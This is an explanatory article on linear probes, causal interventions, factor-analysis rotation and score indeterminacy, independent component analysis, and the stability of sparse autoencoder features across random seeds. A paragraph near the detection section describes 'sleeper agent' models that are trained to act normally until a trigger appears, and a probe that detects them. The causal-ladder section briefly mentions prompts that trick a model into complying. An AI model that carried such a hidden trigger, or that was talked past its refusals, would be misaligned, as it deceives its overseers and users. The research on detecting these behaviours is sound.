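# When a linear probe direction identifies a feature the network actually uses

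## What a linear probe measures and what it leaves open

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network while keeping the network fixed. It uses activations from partway through the network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or in which year a person was born. Since the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, its weights define a direction in activation space. High accuracy alone does not show that this direction is the network's own representation of the property. Other directions may predict the property equally well, the probe may track something that is merely correlated with the property, and later parts of the network may not use what the probe detects.

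Probing spread through research on language and vision networks in the mid-2010s. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places in a machine without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network at the time, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

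### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a new one. An activation is the vector the network holds at one layer and one position while processing an input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream:

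h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that components read from and write to. A component's output can stay in the stream after the last component that uses it has read it, and a probe will still detect it there.

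### A probe for birth years

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, provide a plain example. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, 8,000 prompts that each consisted of a person's name and the words "was born in 19". From each prompt they took the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The probe turns this vector into a score:

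score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimize the squared differences between the scores and the true birth years. For a yes-or-no label, the probe is instead a classifier, which applies either a threshold to the score or a function that turns it into a probability.

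The weights w are the direction the probe reads from. Moving an activation along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not change it. This direction, called the filter, can differ from the pattern, which is the direction in which activations move when the feature changes. A feature is the property that the network is supposed to represent, here the birth year, and it is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) showed that birth years are decodable, using a related regression on the larger Llama 2 13B. Seven directions were enough to explain 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave, and the same procedure found nothing predictive when the labels were shuffled.

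A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of activations can recover a feature, not how much information the activations contain. Alain and Bengio's probes did better at deeper layers, even though each layer computes its output from the layer before and so cannot add information about the input. They improved because a flat boundary separates the classes more cleanly at deeper layers. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if different inputs always produce different activations, then everything in the prompt is in principle recoverable from them. A successful linear probe is therefore informative because it shows that a weighted sum is enough. A failed one does not show that the information is missing, since a nonlinear probe might still recover it.

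### Is the direction unique?

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors can fit the labels perfectly. Emneby and colleagues used about twice as many prompts as dimensions, so their least-squares fit has exactly one solution. But that solution is unique only for one fitting rule on one sample. Suppose two coordinates of the activation rise and fall almost exactly together across the data. A probe can put all its weight on one, all on the other, or half on each, and the scores will hardly differ, although the first two of these directions are at right angles. The least-squares solution will then depend on tiny differences between the coordinates, which may be noise.

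*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an example of this in probes on puzzle-solving networks. On mazes, several probes reached accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9%, but their directions were unstable. On Sudoku, the directions had a clearer structure, but agreement between directions for the same target was only about 0.71 across random seeds.

If the network represents a feature in a subspace of several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can each find a different direction in that subspace. Instability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probes are wrong, but it would still be a mistake to treat any one of these directions as the only one that represents the feature.

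### The intended feature or a correlate?

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that classified a language model's activations by type of reasoning task with 100% accuracy. When they used regression to remove everything in the activations that three format features could predict (the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length), accuracy fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the probe was not detecting reasoning type, but it does not prove that the model lacks any representation of it. If each type comes from its own dataset, removing what the dataset predicts also removes what the type predicts, and no analysis of those activations could separate the two.

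The birth-year direction raises the same problem in a milder form. Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations along it by varying amounts and recorded the model's answers. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated birth year was 0.84 on average, and for the stated year of death it was 0.68. So the direction may represent something broader, perhaps the era a person lived in, or even the size of numbers in general. But these correlations could also come from a direction that represents only birth year, because people born later tend to die later, and a model that kept its facts consistent should shift both.

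The choice of label can also leave it unclear what a probe measures. Emneby and colleagues trained on the true birth year, while Heinzerling and Inui trained on the year the model outputs. The two years are the same when the model answers correctly, so only its errors can show which one a probe tracks.

### Does the network use it?

Even if the direction is stable and tracks only birth year, the network may not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network has one activation for each image patch and one for a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count from these activations. Separately, they copied an object's activation from a two-object image into the same position in a one-object image.

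In the final layers, probes on the object patches predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet a transplant could flip the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers attention has stopped carrying information from the patches to the summary token, so the count is still in the patches but is no longer used. Because their transplants replaced whole activations, the experiment shows which tokens matter at which depth but does not test the probes' directions.

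Language models can also answer wrongly when a probe can recover the correct answer from their activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on final-layer activations from trials in which the model had answered wrongly. In one condition, the probe picked the correct answer from among about 50 candidates in 73.9% of cases.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and observing the output. The network uses the feature if changing the feature's representation changes the output in the way the feature implies. Emneby and colleagues measure this by running the model on someone born in, say, the 1920s, but replacing the activation's component along a candidate direction with the value it takes for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should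 move towards the 1980s. The squared distance that remains is the direction's intervention loss. An output that merely changes or becomes nonsense does not count as success. Other interventions, such as erasing a direction or adding a multiple of it, have their own pitfalls.

By this standard, there is good evidence that Llama 2 uses *some* direction for birth years. Karl Popper was born in 1902, but as Heinzerling and Inui pushed the activations further along such a direction, the model answered 1929, then 1957, then 1968. This does not show that the direction a probe finds is the one the model uses.

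### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate these matters using terms from the statistics of cause and effect. They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to measure (the estimand), the class of interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class (the set of answers equally consistent with the available evidence). A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it up to stated harmless changes. For instance, doubling both w and b changes none of a classifier's decisions when its threshold is zero, so the arbitrary scale of w is harmless.

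Their illustration is a pair of iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, a network that computes with a concept and a network in which the concept is merely recoverable can give exactly the same probe accuracy. More probing of the same kind will never distinguish the two networks, but an intervention can.

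Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. They illustrate the ladder with refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

- **Association.** Do certain activations go together with refusing? A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal.
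- **Intervention.** Does setting the activations to a new value change how often the model refuses? In symbols, the comparison is between p(y | do(h := h′)) and p(y), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. A difference shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.
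- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt, someone tricked the model into complying. Which change to the activations *would have* made it refuse? An answer covers that single run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions.

Evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy (association, intervention, counterfactual) does not support a claim at a higher level. Even evidence at the right level may not be enough, because different interventions can produce the same effect, so the result does not distinguish between them.

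The distinction between association and intervention matters most for probes and is hard to dispute. The distinction between intervention and counterfactual seems less sharp for a neural network than for a patient in a drug trial, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues hold that a true counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed, but they list as an open question when interventions and counterfactuals coincide.

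A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. Language models classified the claims, with limited human checks, and a verb like "encodes" has no agreed causal meaning, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

### Detecting, editing and explaining

A probe used only as a detector has to predict reliably, whether or not the network uses its direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. To find the detector's direction, they took the average activation on prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question like whether it is doing something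 dangerous, and subtracted the average on prompts in which it answers "no". Although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in those prompts, the detector's score ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The detector's success is therefore no reason to think that its particular direction determines whether the model misbehaves. A detector can also work by tracking a correlate of the feature, but only if the two occur together wherever the detector runs. A probe that has learned a dataset's format, for example, will fail when the format changes.

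Editing is a stricter test, because the output has to respond. Heinzerling and Inui compared six birth-year directions on the Popper question. Pushing backwards along the one most correlated with birth year made the answer jump to 1619 and then return to the 1800s. The fifth direction moved the answer more steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.91. The difference is small and comes from a single person, but it shows that the direction that best predicts birth year need not be the best one for changing the answer.

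The precision required also depends on the task. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, classification can use any invertible linear transformation of the representation, because linearly separable classes remain so. Steering a model's behaviour requires the right subspace, but not particular axes within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual component.

To explain a network's output by a feature, one must show that the network ordinarily uses that feature to produce the output. An edit that successfully changes the output does not show this if the added vector mixes several concepts or activates a pathway the network does not normally rely on. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for auditing, early triage and suggesting hypotheses to test with interventions. They consider it a misuse to conclude from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the property.

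## Factor analysis: different directions that fit the data equally well

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unmeasured ones, called factors. Charles Spearman founded it in 1904, when he attributed pupils' results on different tests to a single factor of general intelligence, *g*. Searching a network's activations for features without using labels is a similar task, with the activation's coordinates as the measured variables. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, treats the factor model as a minimal neural network with one hidden layer that generates the data. The mathematics is simple enough to show exactly when different directions fit the data equally well and which of these ambiguities affect a probe.

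### Rotating the factors

The model is

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is a vector of p measured variables and ξ is a vector of m factors, with m smaller than p. Λ is a table of loadings, which state how strongly each variable depends on each factor. The last term, ε, is the part of each variable that the factors do not account for. In the simplest version every factor has variance 1, and the factors and the entries of ε are all uncorrelated with one another. The covariances of the measured variables are then

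Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ holds the variances of ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Now take any rotation matrix R. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and one can insert it into the model for free:

Λξ = ΛRRᵀξ = (ΛR)(Rᵀξ)

The loadings ΛR and the factors Rᵀξ therefore produce the same x as Λ and ξ. The covariances are also the same, because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

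The new solution is as good as the old one only if the rotated factors also satisfy the model's assumptions. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that independent Gaussian (bell-curve) factors always do, because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent component analysis relies on the fact that independent non-Gaussian factors lack this symmetry. In the Gaussian case, more data cannot distinguish the two solutions, because the means and covariances fully determine the distribution of x.

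Suppose four tests each load 0.8 on one of two factors, and each has a leftover variance of 0.36. A rotation by 45 degrees gives these loadings:

| Variable | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (vocabulary) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| x₂ (reading) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| x₃ (algebra) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| x₄ (geometry) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

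The covariance of two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For vocabulary and reading, it was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before the rotation and is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 after it. For vocabulary and algebra, it was 0 and is now 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. Each test still has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

But the two solutions are quite different as accounts of psychology. In the first, people have a verbal ability and a separate mathematical ability. In the second, they have an overall ability that raises all four results, and a leaning towards mathematics that raises two and lowers the other two. We could not tell which account is right from test results, however many we collected.

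The example assumes that the leftover variance of 0.36 is known. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, notes that four variables are never enough to determine these variances when there are two factors. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.711 for vocabulary and reading, for example, would also multiply to 0.64. Adding a third test for each factor would determine the variances, but the factors could still be rotated.

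Some questions have the same answer under every rotation. Suppose Ann scores 1 on the verbal factor and 0 on the mathematical one, and Bob scores the reverse. The distance between them is 1.41 in either solution, so the data determine how different they are overall. But Ann is ahead of Bob on the original factor 1 and level with him on the rotated one. More generally, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call a task identifiable if its result is the same for every version of the model that fits the observations equally well. A non-identifiable model can therefore still be good enough for some purposes.

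### The factor scores

A second ambiguity remains even when theory fixes the rotation and the loadings are known exactly. Each person's p test results give p equations, but the model has p + m unknowns for that person (m factor scores and p leftover terms), so the equations have no unique solution.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through a case with one factor f and four tests that load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on it. The best linear prediction of f from the tests, written f̂, has a variance of only about 0.74, while the model requires the factor to have a variance of 1. Every candidate for the factor therefore has the form

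f = f̂ + u

where u has a variance of 0.26 and no correlation with any of the tests. Apart from that u can be anything. Johnson compares a bell-shaped u with a heavily skewed one, which would mean that a few people have an exceptional amount of the ability. Both give identical test results, because the leftover terms absorb the difference.

We cannot drop u and call f̂ the factor, because f̂ does not satisfy the model. Its variance is too small, and the parts of the tests it does not explain are still correlated, whereas the factor is supposed to explain the correlations between tests.

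The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised the problem in his review of Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*, showing that more than one set of scores could serve as *g*. As Peeters recounts, H. T. H. Piaggio split *g* into a determinate and an indeterminate part in the 1930s, and Louis Guttman later extended the analysis to several correlated factors. Guttman also worked out how much two equally valid versions of a factor can differ.

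The derivation is short. Let ρ be the correlation between the factor and f̂. Since u is uncorrelated with f̂, the variance of f̂ is ρ² and the variance of u is 1 − ρ². If f̂ + u is a valid factor, so is f̂ − u, which has the same variance and the same correlations with every test. The covariance of the two is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

and because both have variance 1, this is also their correlation. No other pair can do worse, since two indeterminate parts cannot be more opposed than u and −u.

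| ρ² | ρ | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.74 (Johnson's four tests) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.78 (the vocabulary example) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Two versions of a factor can be uncorrelated with each other when the correlation ρ between the factor and its best estimate is 0.71, a value that would look respectable in most studies. Johnson suspects that the situation in intelligence research is often worse, because many correlations in that literature lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and values of ρ in that range would allow versions that correlate negatively. But ρ measures how well all the tests together predict the factor, so it can be much higher than the correlations between single tests. In Johnson's own example, the correlations between tests range from 0.20 to 0.48, while ρ is 0.86.

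### One uncertain factor or many?

In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew argued that none of this was paradoxical. On his view the factor is a random quantity, and the test results narrow down its value but do not determine it. Given those results, the factor has a distribution around f̂ with variance 1 − ρ², and an analyst should report that uncertainty along with the estimate.

Michael Maraun rejected this in a 1996 paper that drew sharply conflicting replies. He argued that the only criterion for calling a variable a common factor is that it satisfies the model's equations. Infinitely many variables do, so there is no single factor to be uncertain about. In his view, talk of one hidden quantity behind the tests came from metaphors that researchers had added to the model.

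Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that the uncertainty should be reported, but says that reporting it doesn't solve the problem, because f̂ still doesn't behave as a factor should under the model.

Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether anything outside the equations singles out one of the candidates. For features in a network, the answer depends on the feature. A person's birth year is a fact regardless of what model anyone fits to the activations, so Bartholomew's description suits it well. Maraun's objection applies more strongly to a direction that an algorithm found without labels and a researcher named afterwards, because there may be no independent fact that would make the name correct.

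### More variables

The indeterminate part shrinks as the number of variables grows. For a single factor,

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

where S adds up λ²/(1 − λ²) over all the variables and λ is each variable's loading. Every variable that depends on the factor increases S, so ρ² approaches 1 even if each loading is weak. If all the loadings are equal, the lowest correlation between two valid versions of the factor is as follows.

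| Number of variables | All loadings 0.3 | All loadings 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Piaggio already knew that the indeterminacy of *g* disappears in an infinitely long battery of tests. Peeters proves this for any identified factor model, including those with several correlated factors, and shows that the result does not require Gaussian data. For the proof to hold, the number of factors must stay finite as variables are added, each factor must influence a constant fraction of the variables, and the nonzero loadings must not shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

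Psychologists have long objected to such arguments. Steiger argues that nobody has given a non-circular definition of the infinite domain of further tests, and that the indeterminacy in the existing data remains unchanged. Johnson adds that a new test can change what the factor is. If the first four tests involve mentally rotating objects and the fifth involves finding one's way around a town, the common factor may change from mental rotation to some broader spatial ability.

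These objections carry less weight for a neural network, because its variables already exist. For example, all 4,096 coordinates of an activation in Llama-2-7B are available. The theorem's other assumptions are harder to accept. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables, but many interpretability researchers suspect that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. The factor model also treats whatever the factors don't explain as noise that is mostly uncorrelated across coordinates. In an activation, the unexplained part includes other features, which may also be spread over many coordinates.

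The theorem also doesn't determine the rotation. It assumes that further restrictions have already fixed it, and without them the estimated factors approach the true ones only up to a rotation. With a thousand tests instead of four, we would know each person's position in the plane of the two factors almost exactly, but the data still wouldn't determine whether to describe that position by verbal and mathematical ability or by overall ability and a leaning toward one or the other.

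### Rotating a network

The same freedom exists inside a trained network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) writes a network as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations of one layer and g does everything after it. If we multiply the activations by a rotation Q and change g so that it first undoes the rotation by applying Qᵀ, the network gives exactly the same output for every input, although the activations at that layer have changed.

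We can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the network's behaviour or adding a step to its computation. To do this, we rotate what each component writes to the stream and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read from it. Llama 2 also rescales the stream before each component reads it. Once we move the fixed multiplier for each coordinate into the weights that follow, this rescaling depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. We therefore cannot tell from the network's behaviour which set of axes is the right one for the stream.

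Training may still favour particular axes. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an image-recognition network they had trained to classify scenes. They compared each of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer with 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, materials and colours, that people had marked in a large set of images. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions showing the concept.

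A random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotated layer should have had about as many detectors as the original. So the individual units of this layer were special directions, even though the rotated network would have classified every scene identically.

A plausible reason is that AlexNet applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately, which makes the axes matter during training. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, we should not expect the same result in a residual stream, where no nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate separately.

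The rotation also preserved all the information about the concepts. The count covers only what single units detect, and a linear probe that reads all 256 units can undo the rotation in its weights.

### What the labels settle

Suppose we rotate a network so that each activation h becomes Qh. A probe with weights Qw then gives the same scores that a probe with weights w gave before, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Every probe on the original network has such a counterpart on the rotated one, so if w was the best fit to the labels, Qw is now the best fit. This holds for ordinary least squares and for methods that penalise the length of w, but not for methods that penalise the sum of the absolute weights, because that sum depends on the axes.

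A retrained probe therefore rotates with the network. Its weights may all be different, but it reads the same information from the activation. The later weights that read from the layer rotate in the same way, so the angle between them and the probe's direction does not change. Whether the network uses that direction does not depend on the choice of axes, so the rotation argument is no reason to dismiss the direction as arbitrary.

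Without labels to determine a direction, we need some other criterion for choosing one. Principal component analysis, a common choice, picks the directions along which the data vary most. It would not help in the vocabulary example, because the verbal direction, the mathematical direction and every mixture of the two have the same variance, 1.64.

Suppose the four test results were the coordinates of an activation. A least-squares probe trained on labels for verbal ability would find the weights (0.49, 0.49, 0, 0), and one trained on labels for overall ability would find (0.34, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34). The researcher's choice of label determines a unique direction. But both probes explain 78% of the variance in their labels, as would a probe for any other mixture of the two abilities, so a probe's accuracy can't show which pair of abilities a network would be computing with.

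Unlike a factor score, a probe's score is not indeterminate, because we can calculate it from the activations. It corresponds to f̂, and u is now the probe's error on its labels. Guttman's formula still applies to which property the probe has found. If a probe explains a share ρ² of the variance in one property, the same scores can predict a second property equally well, and the two properties may correlate as weakly as 2ρ² − 1.

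Heinzerling and Inui's regression explained 91% of the variance in birth year, for which the formula gives 0.82. In the worst case, the same scores could predict another property equally well even though it has a correlation of only 0.82 with birth year. The formula does not show that such a property exists or has a sensible meaning. But features that correlate with the target in a probe's training data are obvious candidates, and adding more names from the same population would not rule them out.

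## Assumptions that make directions unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotational freedom of factor analysis by assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. Engineers use ICA to separate mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. An activation is also a mixture, so similar assumptions might single out a network's features.

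### Independent component analysis

The basic model is

x = As

Suppose we observe only x = As, where s is a vector of n independent sources and A is an invertible n × n mixing matrix. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale. The remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling a source and halving its column of A gives the same x. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the underlying mathematics to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

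The method works because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so we can find the sources by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution with short tails, and positive for one with heavy tails.

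Take two independent sources, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, and look at the data along a direction at angle θ to the first source. The excess kurtosis in that direction is

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

A uniform distribution has κ = −1.2, which gives these values:

| Angle from the first source | Two uniform sources | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 0 |
| 22.5° | −0.9 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 0 |
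| 67.5° | −0.9 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.2 | 0 |

The uniform sources fill a square, and the kurtosis is furthest from zero in the directions parallel to its sides. The Gaussian sources form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

This would settle which account of the pupils was right in the four school tests example. If verbal and mathematical ability were independent and uniform, and the tests measured them without noise, the kurtosis would be −1.2 along those two axes and −0.6 along overall ability. With noise, we could still identify the axes but not calculate each pupil's abilities exactly.

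Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. Rescaling the data to have variance 1 in every direction leaves only a rotation undetermined. If two sets of axes both give independent variables, then in each set the logarithm of the probability density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in both. But a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues is diagonal in only one set of axes, up to order and sign, so the two sets must be the same.

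The proof fails for Gaussians because the second derivative of a Gaussian's log density is constant. If every source is Gaussian with variance 1, the matrix of second derivatives is the identity times −1, which is diagonal in any axes. For other distributions the second derivative varies, so we can find a point where all the eigenvalues differ. The proof still works with a single Gaussian source, since its constant value can differ from the others.

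### Nonlinear mixtures

ICA assumes that the sources combine linearly. Suppose instead that x = f(s), where f can be any smooth invertible function. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is then not enough to determine the sources, whatever their distributions. Their argument generalises a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

Suppose we know people's heights and weights, and we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and the percentile therefore count as two independent sources. But we could have started with weight, or almost any other combination of the two measurements, and constructed a matching percentile the same way. We could also transform each variable to have any distribution, so knowing the distributions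 of the true sources would not help us identify them.

Several kinds of assumptions can restore uniqueness, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy formalize the reasoning they share. A transformation of the hidden variables goes undetected only if it is compatible with both the assumed mixing functions and the assumed source distributions. Restricting either the functions or the distributions leaves fewer such transformations.

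One way to recover the sources is to use an auxiliary variable, such as the time of each observation. The sources must then be independent across time lags as well as at each moment, which is a much stronger constraint. The variable can also mark segments or environments in which the sources have different distributions but mix in the same way. A single function f must then account for all the environments. Recovery is often less complete than in linear ICA, since each source may be known only up to a nonlinear function of itself. In the simplest models with changing variances, we recover only the squares of the sources and so lose their signs.

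Paired data can also make directions unique. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a proof that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method will not separate them.

Sparsity can also help. It can mean that each hidden variable affects only a few measured ones, or that only a few hidden variables are active at a time. Most work on language models relies on the second kind.

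Training a probe on labels gives a definite direction without any of these assumptions. We need them to find features without labels, and therefore to ask whether the labelled property is one of the units into which the activations naturally divide.

### Do features in language models qualify?

Non-Gaussianity is the easiest of ICA's assumptions to accept for a language model. Most text isn't about Paris, so a feature for Paris would be zero most of the time. A feature that is present at a fixed strength in 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

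Independence is much more doubtful. Birth year and death year, for example, are strongly correlated. Birth year and lifespan are closer to independent, so ICA might return that pair instead. Both pairs contain the same information, but only the first includes death year as a separate variable. If the network computes with death year, independence would be the wrong criterion for finding it.

Basic ICA also requires as many sources as dimensions, whereas a language model may have far more features than dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, is nearly the same model as ICA but with noise and more components than dimensions. Even if we knew every feature's direction, we would need a further assumption to tell which features were active.

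Suppose three features in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An activation of (0.71, 0.71) could mean that the third feature is fully active or that the first two are each active at 0.71. Sparsity favours the first interpretation because it uses one feature instead of two. This preference is reasonable if features are rarely active together. But if the first two features always occurred together at equal strength, the sparsest solution would give the pair a single direction, even if the network later used them separately.

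### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation h into a longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. Some SAEs encourage sparsity with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths for each activation.

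If sparsity determined the directions in practice, SAEs that began from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

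Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

The threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in hundreds of dimensions have a cosine near zero. But it is not very strict, because directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.707 and would count as a match. In the school-test example, a turn of 45 degrees changed verbal ability into overall ability.

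Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar feature. So a clear description is not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

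They also found that larger SAEs agreed less, longer training increased agreement, and SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Each SAE below has 16,384 features.

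| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty produced by far the most stable features but reconstructed the activations least accurately, so its stability may come partly from the penalty pushing every run towards the same imperfect solution. Principal component analysis also gives the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions need not be the network's features.

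The network seems to rely less on unstable features than on stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the TopK SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than deleting stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those features are active.

The unstable features may also be less arbitrary than they look. In an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Different SAEs consistently found almost all of the other 80 features, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The SAEs recovered the plane but learned different directions within it. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, but only within that plane.

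Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable features from one run lay largely in the same subspace as those from another. But the effective dimension of that subspace was about 60% of the full space's dimension, so two runs could overlap considerably without having found a small, well-defined group of features. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

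They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost none of the stable features remained across a wide range of matching thresholds, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful check on an SAE, but it does not show that the network uses a feature.

### Neurons as a preferred basis

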